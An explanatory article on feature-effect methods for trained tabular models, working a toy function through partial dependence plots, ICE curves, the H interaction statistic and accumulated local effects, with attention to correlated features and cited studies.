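# Partial dependence plots, LIME, GA2M and explainable neural networks: how each shows the effect of features in a trained model

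## What a feature effect is

Partial dependence plots, LIME, GA2M and explainable neural networks are four techniques for showing how a machine-learning model uses its input variables. All four work on tabular data, in which each row is a case (a loan applicant, a patient, a house) and each column is an input variable, or feature, such as age or income. A training procedure fits the model to rows with known outcomes. The trained model then uses the features of a new row to make a prediction, such as a price or the probability that a borrower will default.

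In some models, the equation shows the effect of a feature. If a linear regression gives age a coefficient of 0.3, one more year adds 0.3 to the prediction, whatever the person's other features. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, treat such a coefficient as the ideal of an interpretable feature effect. A neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees has no such number, but the people who run these models often need one. For instance, US lenders must tell consumers why they were denied credit. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, cite this duty as a reason to explain credit models.

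Scholbeck and colleagues use the term "feature effect" broadly to mean the direction and size of the change in a prediction when a feature's value changes. For models more complicated than a straight line, "the change in a prediction" can mean several things, and the four techniques do not all show the same one.

### The model and the world

A trained model is a function, f, that takes feature values and returns a number, always the same number for the same values. The effect of age in f is a property of f, and it can differ from the effect of ageing on a person's risk of disease. This can happen if the training data was sparse, or if the model relies on a feature that is only correlated with the real cause.

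Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, distinguish two uses of an explanation. An analyst may want only to understand the model, without drawing conclusions about the process that produced the data. Or the analyst may use the model to study how the features relate to the outcome, in which case the explanation holds only under extra assumptions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives an example of each use. Loan applicants want to know why a particular model scored them as it did, so an explanation for them should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find a causal mechanism needs an explanation that is true to the data.

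A model can predict well and still misrepresent how the features relate to the outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared post-hoc explanations with the true process behind the data and found that their agreement varied widely across pairings of dataset and model, even where average performance looked strong. One cause it examines is the Rashomon effect, in which several equally accurate models relate the features to the outcome in different ways.

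A readable model carries the same risk. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues designed the explainable neural network at the bank Wells Fargo. In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018), they distinguish the network's explainability (a clear account of what it computes) from its "recoverability" (whether that account matches the process that generated the data). They add that in practice a user will never know how much recoverability a given network has.

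### A function with known effects

Nobody can check an explanation of a real model against the right answer by eye, so it helps to have a small function whose effects anyone can work out by hand:

f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3

Treat f as a finished model with three features. Let each feature follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the three be independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. (Real features are usually correlated, which complicates much of what follows.)

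The standard way to break down such a function is functional decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, which *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) traces back to Hoeffding in 1948. It writes f as the sum of a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair of features, and so on up to a piece that involves all of them. The curve for a single feature is its main effect, the part of the prediction that depends on that feature alone. A piece for two or more features is an interaction, the part that depends on them jointly and cannot be reproduced by adding separate effects. The number of pieces doubles with each added feature, so three features give eight pieces and ten give 1,024 (Molnar, *Functional Decomposition*).

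Many different sets of pieces can add up to f. For example, one could move x1 out of its own curve and into the surface for x1 and x3, and the total would stay the same. Molnar gives an example in which the main effect of a feature includes the number of shoes you own and the highest-order interaction subtracts it again. A further condition rules this out. When the features are independent, *SAILS* (2026) states that every piece other than the constant must average to zero over each of the features it contains. Only one decomposition then remains. To find the piece for a chosen set of features, *GRANITE* (2026) averages f over all the other features, then subtracts every smaller piece already found.

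For the example, the recipe runs like this:

- Constant. The average of x1 is 0, the average of x2² is 1, and the average of 2·x1·x3 is 0, so the constant is 1.
- x1 alone. With x1 fixed and the others averaged out, f becomes x1 + 1. Subtracting the constant leaves x1.
- x2 alone. The same step gives x2², and subtracting the constant leaves x2² − 1.
- x3 alone. The product 2·x1·x3 averages to zero over x1, so f becomes 1 whatever the value of x3. Nothing remains after the subtraction.
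- x1 and x3 together. Averaging over x2 gives x1 + 1 + 2·x1·x3. After the constant and the main effect of x1 come off, 2·x1·x3 remains.

The remaining pieces are all zero, and the result is f(x) = 1 + x1 + (x2² − 1) + 2·x1·x3.

These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f, hence the name ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. The main effect of x1 has variance 1, the main effect of x2 has variance 2 (the variance of a squared standard normal), and the interaction has variance 4. The total is 7, so more than half of the variance in the predictions comes from the interaction.

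Main effects and interactions depend on the population as well as the function. Copying the pieces from the formula instead of following the recipe nearly works here, but only because the features have mean zero. Molnar's counterexample is a product of two features that are always positive. The formula has no term for either feature alone, yet raising one always raises the prediction, so it would be odd to say that it has no effect of its own. In our example, if the mean of x1 were 1 instead of 0, averaging 2·x1·x3 over x1 would give 2·x3, so x3 would gain a main effect even though the formula hadn't changed.

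### Slope, average curve and term

At least three different things go by the name of "the effect" of a feature. One is the slope of f at a single point: how fast the prediction changes as the feature moves slightly and everything else stays put. Another is the average curve over a population, which comes from setting the feature to a given value for everybody, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other values. The last is a term in the model's own formula. For the example they are:

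| Feature | Slope at a point | Average curve | Terms that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 + 2·x3 | x1 + 1 | x1 and 2·x1·x3 |
| x2 | 2·x2 | x2² | x2² |
| x3 | 2·x1 | 1 (flat) | 2·x1·x3 |

The average curve for x1 is a straight line that rises by 1 for each unit of x1. For an individual case, the slope depends on x3, and is 3 when x3 is 1 but −1 when x3 is −1. For every case with x3 below −0.5, about 31% of this population, a small increase in x1 lowers the prediction. The rising line correctly summarizes the average but has the wrong sign for these cases. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism using a similar function, x1 + 2·x1·x2, where the average curve for x1 does not reveal the interaction.

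For x2, the slope can mislead. A step from −0.5 to 0.5 leaves the prediction unchanged, because both values have the same square, even though the slope of −1 at x2 = −0.5 implies a drop of 1. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should replace derivatives with forward differences, meaning the change in the prediction after a step of a stated size. They also object to summarising a curved effect by its average slope. The average slope of x2 is zero, since the falling half of the parabola cancels the rising half, yet x2 contributes twice as much variance through its main effect as x1 does.

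The prediction's slope in x3 is 2·x1, so x3 affects the prediction wherever x1 is not exactly zero, which is almost everywhere. Moving x3 from −1 to 1 raises the prediction by 6 when x1 = 1.5 and lowers it by 6 when x1 = −1.5. Across the population these changes cancel, so the average curve is flat and x3 has no main effect. An analyst who dropped x3 because of its flat curve would lose the interaction, which accounts for 4 of the 7 units of variance.

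Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, distinguishes a feature's standalone effect from its in-context effect. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction for a random background case when its value for that feature is replaced with the value from the case under study. The in-context effect is the prediction for the case under study minus the prediction after its own value is replaced with a background value. For x3 the standalone effect is 0 and the in-context effect is 2·x1·x3, so the feature acts entirely through its interaction with x1. Features in real models tend to act both alone and through interactions. In a medical-insurance model that Oh analysed, smoking had a large standalone effect on the predicted cost, plus an interaction component that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

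Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) show in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that, if the pieces are fixed in the way they propose, the average curve of a feature is its main effect plus the constant. In the example, the average curve is x1 + 1 and the main effect is x1. The slope has no such simple relation to either, because it includes every interaction involving the feature.

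### Additive models and the scale of an effect

There is a family of models in which the three senses agree. An additive model, or GAM (generalised additive model), consists of one curve per feature and adds the curves up. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, write it as

g(y) = s1(x1) + s2(x2) + … + sp(xp)

where y is the prediction, each s is a shape function (the curve that the model has learned for one feature), and g is a link function, to which the next paragraphs return. Suppose for now that g does nothing. The slope for a feature is then the slope of its own curve, whatever the other features are, and the average curve is that same curve up to a constant. One picture per feature describes the whole model.

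An additive model, however, leaves out interactions, retaining only the first-order effects in the decomposition (*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026). For the running example, the additive model with the lowest squared error is x1 + x2², which accounts for 3 of the 7 units of variance. Its curve for x3 would be flat, however flexible the curves were allowed to be.

The link function matters when the prediction is a probability, because a sum of curves can take any value but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The model therefore usually adds up its curves on another scale, commonly log-odds, and converts the total to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is one half and positive when p is larger.

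A curve on the log-odds scale is easy to misread. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the log-odds. For someone who starts at −2, the probability goes from about 12% to 27%. For someone who starts at 2, it goes from about 88% to 95%, which is about half as large an increase in percentage points. For this reason, Scholbeck and colleagues warn against reading a term in a logistic regression as a direct effect on the predicted risk. A model with no interactions in log-odds will also generally have interactions in probability, so a claim about an effect, or about the lack of an interaction, has to be stated with its scale.

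### Where the four methods stand

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model over a whole population. Hiabu and colleagues' more precise test for a global explanation is that two cases with the same value of a feature receive the same main effect for it, however much they differ otherwise. In the example, the main effect of x1 meets this test, but the slope with respect to x1 does not, because two cases with the same x1 can have different values of x3. People who build models often want both kinds of explanation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe engineers who use global analyses to find the dominant variables and local ones to examine particular failures.

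The other division concerns where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that uses the outputs of a trained model. A self-interpretable model needs no such procedure, because its structure shows how the features enter its predictions. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues class partial dependence plots and LIME as post-hoc methods, and GA2M and the explainable neural network (xNN) as self-interpretable models. The grouping is useful, though Molnar's *Methods Overview* points out that the border is blurrier than the two names suggest.

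*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, a post-hoc method which draws the average curve just described. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), another post-hoc method, was published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016. It fits a simple model, typically linear, to the outputs of f around a single case, so that the simple model's coefficients resemble slopes.

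GA2M and xNN are self-interpretable models. Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). It is an additive model with a few extra terms for selected pairs of features, such as x1 and x3 in the example. The xNN, from Vaughan and colleagues (2018), is a neural network structured as a sum of curves. Each curve is applied to one weighted sum of the features, so it can involve many features.

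## Partial dependence plots and the average effect of a feature

A partial dependence plot (PDP) draws the average curve introduced above: the mean prediction when every case has the same value of one feature. For feature j and a chosen value v, Friedman defines the height of the curve as

PDj(v) = E[ f(v, X−j) ]

Here X−j stands for all the features except j, and E is the average over their joint distribution in the population. Analysts rarely know that distribution, so in practice they average over n rows of data. The calculation uses only the outputs of f, so it works for any kind of model.

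Friedman also considered averaging only over cases where feature j has the value v. The resulting curve includes the effects of other features correlated with j, so a feature that the model ignores could still appear to matter. The definition above avoids this, but when features are correlated, it can include predictions for cases that could not exist.

### A curve from four rows

The running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3, makes the procedure easy to follow. To draw the curve for x1 from four rows of data:

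1. Choose a grid of values for x1, here −1, 0 and 1.
2. Write −1 into the x1 column of every row and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average the four predictions.
4. Do the same for 0 and 1, then join the averages with a line.

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | f | f with x1 = −1 | f with x1 = 0 | f with x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
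| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Mean | | | | 2.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The curve passes through 0, 1.5 and 3, rising by 1.5 for each unit of x1. Over the whole population, the curve is x1 + 1, which rises by only 1 per unit. The slopes differ because the slope is 1 plus twice the average of x3, which is 0.25 in these four rows and 0 in the population.

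The same four rows give x2² + 0.75 for x2, which has the right shape but sits slightly too high. For x3 they give a line that rises by 1.5 per unit, although the population curve is flat. The shape is wrong only for x3 because x3 interacts with another feature and x2 does not. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that, in general, once the analyst centres a curve by subtracting its mean, the choice of rows adds error only through interactions that involve the plotted feature, and the variance of that error shrinks as 1/n. In the example, the slope for x3 is twice the sample mean of x1, so its standard error is 2/√n, which is 1 with four rows and about 0.06 with a thousand.

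Practitioners disagree about whether to average predictions over the training data or over rows the model has not seen. Heiß and colleagues tested both on simulated data with known effects, using additive models with pairwise terms and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), some well tuned and some deliberately overfitted. Using the training rows introduced no noticeable bias, even for the overfitted models. Holding out a fifth of the data made the plots less accurate, because it left fewer rows for both fitting the model and averaging.

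In one test, the researchers trained an overfitted XGBoost model on 1,250 rows and measured how much the curve for an interacting feature varied when they repeated the whole process on new data. The variance was 0.086 when they computed the curve on the training rows and 0.112 when they used held-out rows. It fell to 0.046 with cross-validation, which averages the curves from five models, each computed on rows its model had not seen. Only about 0.003 of the 0.086 came from the choice of rows to average over. Nearly all the rest came from the model changing from one training sample to the next, so averaging over more rows would not reduce it.

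### The cost, and faster methods for trees

The direct method makes a prediction for every row of the data at each grid value, so a curve with k grid values and n rows takes k·n predictions. With 100 grid values and 10,000 rows, that is a million predictions for each feature. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* describes this method for users of the Python library scikit-learn. Friedman suggested using a subsample of the rows when the full calculation takes too long.

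Friedman also gave a shortcut for decision trees that needs no data. A tree sends each case down a path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds a prediction. To find the curve's value at v, the algorithm starts at the root with a weight of 1. At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that matches v. At any other split, it follows both branches and divides the weight between them in proportion to the training rows that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves it reaches. scikit-learn uses this method by default for the tree models that support it.

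The shortcut is only an approximation. The fraction at a split is computed from only the rows that reached it, and an earlier split on the plotted feature may already have filtered those rows. If it has, and the features are correlated, the fraction is the wrong weight for the average in the definition. Liu and colleagues show that methods using this approximation can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions, and that more data does not necessarily remove the error.

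The FastPD algorithm computes the direct average exactly and quickly. A case reaches a leaf if it meets every condition on the path there. The conditions on the plotted feature depend only on v, while the remaining conditions depend only on the data row. FastPD therefore calculates the share of rows that meet the remaining conditions once for each leaf, and reuses it for every v. Its running time grows with the number of grid values plus the number of rows, while the direct method's grows with the product of the two.

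In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) turn each path from root to leaf into a logical formula that records which features take the chosen value and which keep their value in the data. They then compute the curves from these formulas. They timed the methods on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using an ensemble of 100 trees. For exact curves of every feature at five grid values, scikit-learn took 58.5 minutes, FastPD 99 seconds and Woodelf++ 14.5 seconds. With 100 grid values, Woodelf++ took 14.8 seconds, and they estimate that scikit-learn would take 19 hours.

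This speed also removes the need to guess a good grid. A tree ensemble's prediction changes only where a feature crosses a split threshold, so computing the curve at every threshold captures all of its changes. Wettenstein and colleagues give the example of a fraud model whose prediction spikes at a salary of 60,000 because some people leave the form's default unchanged. A grid of 1,000 evenly spaced values could miss that spike. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 thresholds gave the exact curve, whereas 100 evenly spaced values blurred its jumps.

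### One curve for each case

A PDP is an average, no matter how many rows and grid values are used to compute it. Friedman notes that this average fully captures a feature's role if f is the sum or product of one part that contains only that feature and another that does not contain it. The product case fails when the other part averages to zero. In 2·x1·x3, x1 averages to zero, so the curve for x3 is flat.

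The remedy of Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, is to skip the averaging. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve per case, showing how the prediction for that case changes as the feature moves and its other features stay fixed. The PDP is the average of these curves. (Friedman had already suggested checking the average against the curves of a few random cases.)

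The rows of the table above are ICE curves for x1. Rows A and D rise by 3 per unit, row B rises by 1, and row C falls by 1. For x3, the curve of a case is

(x1 + x2²) + 2·x1·x3

which is a straight line in x3 with slope 2·x1. Half the lines in the population rise and half fall, and in nearly a third of cases the slope is steeper than 2 in one direction or the other. An analyst who sees this fan of lines around a flat average would not conclude that x3 is irrelevant.

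Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training an ensemble of boosted trees on 1,000 simulated cases. In these cases, the outcome rises with a feature X2 at a rate of 5 when another feature, X3, is at least zero, and falls at the same rate otherwise. The PDP for X2 was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross of rising and falling lines.

ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore offer a centred version that shifts all the curves to meet at one point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. They also plot the slopes of the curves. For x3 in the running example, the slope plot is a stack of horizontal lines at heights 2·x1. For x2, all the slopes fall on a single line, 2·x2, because the curves are identical parabolas at different heights. Parallel curves mean that the feature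 has no interactions in the model. A PDP cannot show this, since the average of parallel curves may look the same as the average of crossing ones.

A random forest (another ensemble of trees) predicted the median home price of neighbourhoods in the Boston housing data. Its PDP for the age of the homes was almost flat and sloped slightly down, but the centred curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods of larger homes and fall in neighbourhoods of smaller ones.

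Colouring the curves works if the analyst guesses which other feature interacts with the plotted one. With many features there are many candidates to try, and with thousands of cases the curves merge into a solid block. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn clinical researchers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that curves can also diverge because the model has fitted noise.

### Finding the pairs that interact

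A two-feature PDP shows the partner directly. It fixes two features at chosen values, averages over the rest, and draws the result as a surface or heat map. For x1 and x3 in the running example, only x2 remains to average over, and the surface is

PD13(v, w) = v + 1 + 2·v·w

The last term is the interaction, and it appears in the plot as a slope along v that changes with w.

Friedman used such plots on a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemical composition. The prediction hardly depended on gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and the effect of each grew as the other increased.

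A two-feature plot with k values per feature needs k² grid points, and 397 features form 78,606 pairs. For the fraud data, Wettenstein and colleagues estimate that scikit-learn would need 35 days to compute all the two-feature plots on a five-by-five grid. Woodelf++ computed them in 19 seconds. An analyst can't look through that many plots, so they need a number to rank the pairs.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, supply one, known as the H statistic. If two features do not interact, their joint surface is the sum of their separate curves, once all three have a mean of zero. The statistic measures how far this fails:

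Hjk² = sum of (PDjk − PDj − PDk)² ÷ sum of PDjk²

Both sums run over the rows of the data, with each curve and surface evaluated at that row's values. H² is therefore the share of the joint surface's variance that the two separate curves do not account for. For x1 and x3, the centred surface is x1 + 2·x1·x3, which has variance 5. The curves leave out 2·x1·x3, which has variance 4, so H² is 4/5 = 0.8. For the other two pairs, H² is zero.

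A second version measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together, and divides by the variance of the whole model's predictions. It gives 4/7, or about 0.57, for both x1 and x3, and zero for x2. Friedman and Popescu suggest starting with this version to find the features that interact with others, then using the pairwise version to find which features each of them interacts with.

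The pairwise H² can be large for an interaction that hardly affects the predictions. Suppose f had an extra term of 0.01·x4·x5, where x4 and x5 are two more independent features with the same distribution. Neither would have a main effect, so their separate curves would be flat and H² would be 1, its value for a pure interaction, although the term adds only 0.0001 to a variance of 7. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu recommend dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. The result is then 4/7 for x1 and x3 and about 0 for x4 and x5.

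Even when the true process has no interactions, a trained model will usually contain a few by chance, so H² will rarely be exactly zero. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, Friedman and Popescu build artificial datasets without any interaction. They fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the rows, and add them back to its predictions to create new outcomes. They then train the full model on these outcomes and compute H². Repeating this many times shows which values arise by chance. The check is slow because it retrains the model each time. Computing H² directly is also slow, since the joint surface at each of n rows is an average over n rows.

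### The best additive approximation

An analyst with one PDP per feature can approximate the model's prediction for a case by starting from the mean prediction and adding the height of each centred curve at the case's feature values. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that, if the features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves has a smaller average squared difference from the model f.

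In symbols, let cj be the centred curve of feature j, and let

g(x) = E[f] + c1(x1) + … + cp(xp)

Selbæk and Hammer derive the result from the functional decomposition, but a direct argument is short:

1. If the features are independent, fixing xj at v leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. So PDj(v) equals the average of f among the cases that really have xj = v.
2. Among those cases, g has the same average. It contains E[f] + cj(v), which is PDj(v), and the curves of the other features average to zero. The error r = f − g therefore averages to zero at every value of every single feature.
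3. Any rival sum of curves can be written as g + d, where d is also a constant plus one curve per feature. The average of r·d is zero, because each curve in d is constant among cases that share a value of its feature, and r averages to zero among those cases.
4. The average squared error of the rival is therefore E[r²] + E[d²]. This is larger than E[r²] unless d is zero.

In the running example, g is x1 + x2², the best additive model given earlier, so the three plots together account for 3/7 of the variance in the predictions and miss the 4/7 that comes from the interaction. Adding up the population curves gives 1 for row A in the table, where the model predicts 3, and 3 for row C, where the model predicts −1.

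The theorem implies that neither more data, a finer grid nor any other set of single-feature curves would reduce the missing 4/7. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a complex model with these plots loses the same information as replacing the model with its best additive approximation. The complex model still uses the interaction when it makes predictions, so its users get the accuracy without seeing where it comes from.

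It also follows that stretching or shrinking the curves cannot improve the sum. If an analyst fits a weight to each curve and the reconstruction gets clearly better on new data, a likely cause is correlation between features, which invalidates the first step of the proof.

For a classifier, the theorem applies to whichever scale the analyst plots, probabilities or log-odds, and the curves can capture a different share of the variance on each.

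### Current uses

Researchers use PDPs to see whether a model has learned a plausible relationship and where its predictions change fastest. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest that predicts heart disease from 11 features in 1,189 patient records. One feature is ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise. The average predicted risk rises slowly up to a depression of about 2 mm, then steeply, and levels off at roughly 0.7 beyond 3 mm. The ICE curves for individual patients vary much more. Some are U-shaped and others only rise, so the average does not describe every patient.

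Another of their plots shows why such a curve is not medical advice. Patients whose chest-pain category is "asymptomatic" have a much higher average predicted risk than those with typical angina, the chest pain that doctors classically associate with the disease. Chest pain does not protect the heart, but the pattern may reflect which patients without pain get a cardiac examination. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe their plots as associations that the model has learned, and they advise against drawing clinical conclusions from the plots because they did not test the forest on separate patients.

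A newer use reverses the direction and starts from a curve that an expert already knows. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a network to fit the data and to have a given partial dependence at the same time. The quantity that training minimises is

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (distance between the network's partial dependence and the known curve)

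where both parts are mean squared differences and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The expert need only know the form of the curve, such as a sine wave of unknown height and frequency. Training then alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the unknown numbers in the curve.

They tested the method on a standard artificial problem with ten features, five of them irrelevant. Two of the relevant features interact through a sine of their product. They constrained the joint partial dependence on these two features and trained networks on 300, 150 and 50 cases. At every size, the constrained networks predicted better than ordinary ones and had more accurate partial dependence.

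Imposing the curve at evenly spaced points, including in regions with little data, helped. With only 50 cases, knowing just the form of the curve and imposing it evenly worked better than knowing the exact curve and imposing it only where there were data. The constraint also made the network's performance fall less when the researchers removed all training cases with high values of one feature and then tested the network on such cases.

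The constraint applies only to the average curve, so the individual curves can still vary. If an expert required a flat average curve for x3 in the running example, f would satisfy the requirement, and so would a model that ignores x3. Under this constraint, only the prediction error in the other half of the formula could distinguish the two models. Claes and colleagues constrain the joint surface of their interacting pair. Doing the same for x1 and x3 would distinguish the models, but the expert would have to know beforehand which features interact.

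## Partial dependence when features are correlated

When features are correlated, a PDP includes cases that never occur, because it changes one feature and leaves the others alone. In a model of wages, for example, setting tenure to thirty years for everybody gives 25-year-olds thirty years of tenure. *TWICE* (2026), an analysis of a real wage model, adds a second kind of plot for this reason. The problem is worse for astronomers who infer the contents of a planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, because brightness at one wavelength is closely related to brightness at others. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, point out that changing one wavelength bin alone easily produces a physically impossible spectrum.

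The model still returns a prediction for an impossible case, and the PDP includes it in the average. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3, suppose that x1 and x3 now have a correlation of 0.8. Among real cases with x3 = 2, the average x1 is 1.6, and only about 0.4% have a negative x1. But the PDP computes the height of the curve at x3 = 2 using the x1 values of the whole population, half of which are negative. We can calculate f exactly for these cases because we know its formula. A trained model would have had almost no such cases in its training data, so its predictions for them could be almost anything.

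### Same predictions, different plots

A simpler pair of models shows how much the curve can depend on these predictions. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, and let one model be f = x1 and the other f = x2. Each model's predictions have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Yet the first model's PDP is a rising line for x1 and flat for x2, while the second model's is flat for x1 and a rising line for x2.

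Both sets of plots are correct. The models really do disagree about a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, but the data contain no such case. Small accidents of training could decide which of the two models an analyst ends up with, and therefore which feature appears to matter. (Additive models face the same ambiguity when they divide an effect between correlated features.)

A third model, f = x1 + (x1 − x2)², predicts almost the same as the first on this population because the squared term averages only 0.02. But its PDP for x1 is x1 + x1² + 1, which rises from 1 to 7 as x1 goes from 0 to 2, while the average prediction among real cases rises by about 2. Nearly all the extra height in the PDP comes from pairs of values that never occur together.

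Trained models show the same problem. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases close to the line x2 = x1, with x1 + x2² as the true outcome, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x1, the PDP for x1 was much too high because it averaged in predictions for low x1 combined with high x2, a region without data where the tree greatly overestimated the outcome.

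Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on each of 50 simulated datasets. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, about the most possible given the noise. But on many of the datasets, their PDPs were too inaccurate to be of much use. High accuracy on realistic cases therefore does not show that a PDP is accurate, because the PDP also depends on the network's predictions for unrealistic cases.

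Extrapolation does not always make a PDP misleading. A simple model with the correct form may extrapolate well. Using census data on 30,162 people, Apley found that a boosted-tree model of income had PDPs nearly identical to plots that avoid extrapolation.

### Averaging over realistic cases

One way to avoid impossible cases is Friedman's alternative of averaging only over cases that really have the value v, or one close to it. The result is a conditional-average plot, which Apley calls an M plot:

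Mj(v) = E[ f(X) | Xj = v ]

The bar means "among cases where". This curve also includes the effects of correlated features. For the model f = x1 above, the curve for x2 rises by 0.99 per unit, although the model ignores x2. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, in which a variable's estimated effect includes the effect of a correlated variable that the analyst left out.

Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects (ALE), published in its journal version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. Like the conditional average, it uses realistic cases, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth model,

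ALEj(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xj | Xj = z ] dz − constant

where the integral runs from about the lowest observed value of the feature up to v, and the constant gives the curve a mean of zero. Taking the slope removes the main effects of the other features, and adding the slopes up again recovers the feature's own main effect, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains.

A decision tree has jumps instead of useful slopes, so the practical algorithm uses small steps:

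1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, make two predictions, one with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. Keep the other features as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
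5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

We can compute an ALE curve from the four rows used earlier to draw a PDP by dividing x3 into two intervals, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Rows B and C fall in the first interval, and rows A and D in the second. Raising x3 by 1 changes the prediction by 2·x1, which is −2 for B and 4 for C, an average of 1. For A and D the change is 2. Before centring, the ALE curve is therefore 0 at x3 = −1, 1 at x3 = 0 and 3 at x3 = 1. The PDP rises by 1.5 in both intervals because it averages over all four rows in each.

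The subtraction in step 2 cancels every part of the prediction that does not involve the plotted feature. For f = x1, the ALE curve for x2 is correctly flat. For the model with the squared term, the ALE curve for x1 rises by 2.04 between 0 and 2, compared with 6 for the PDP.

ALE is also fast to compute. It takes two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, whereas the direct PDP takes one per row for every grid value. On the census data, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds on Apley's laptop, and a PDP with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes. Exact algorithms have since made PDPs fast to compute for tree ensembles, so ALE's speed advantage matters most for other kinds of model.

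### Three curves for one feature

Let ρ be the correlation between x1 and x3 in the running example, with x2 still independent of both. Up to constants, the three methods give these curves:

| Feature | PDP | ALE | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | x1 + ρ·x1² | x1 + 2ρ·x1² |
| x2 | x2² | x2² | x2² |
| x3 | 0 (flat) | ρ·x3² | ρ·x3 + 2ρ·x3² |

Because x1 and x3 are correlated standard normal features, the average of x1 among cases with x3 = v is ρ·v. The PDP for x3 instead uses the overall average of x1, which is zero, so x3 drops out. For ALE, the slope of f in x3 is 2·x1, which averages 2ρ·z among cases with x3 = z. Adding up these slopes gives ρ·v². For the conditional average, replacing x1 with ρ·v in the terms x1 and 2·x1·x3 gives ρ·v + 2ρ·v².

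With ρ = 0.8, moving x3 from 0 to 1 changes the three curves by 0, 0.8 and 2.4, because each curve measures a different quantity.

The PDP gives x3 an effect of 0, which is the average change in the prediction if x3 went from 0 to 1 for everybody and nothing else changed. This average weights everyone equally, including people for whom one of those values would be unrealistic.

The conditional average's 2.4 is the difference between the average prediction for cases with x3 = 1 and the average for cases with x3 = 0. The two groups contain different cases, and those with x3 = 1 also have a higher x1, which contributes 0.8 through the main effect of x1 and 1.6 through the interaction. This curve is needed to guess the model's prediction from x3 alone.

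ALE's 0.8 is the sum of many small changes in the prediction, each averaged over cases that already have about that value of x3. For cases at x3 = 0, x1 averages zero, so a small increase in x3 doesn't change the prediction on average. For cases at x3 = 1, x1 averages 0.8 and the prediction rises at a rate of 1.6. Over the whole step, the changes add up to 0.8, halfway between these rates. ALE leaves out the main effect of x1, but the correlation still determines which values of x1 enter the interaction.

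### Weaknesses of ALE

An ALE curve is hard to read when features interact strongly, because the cases used to compute the start of the curve are not those used to compute the end. Apley discusses the product x1·x2 with correlated features, for which the PDP is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola, and doubts that main effects mean much there. Apley calls the choice between the two curves "largely academic", because an analyst facing a strong interaction should plot both features together.

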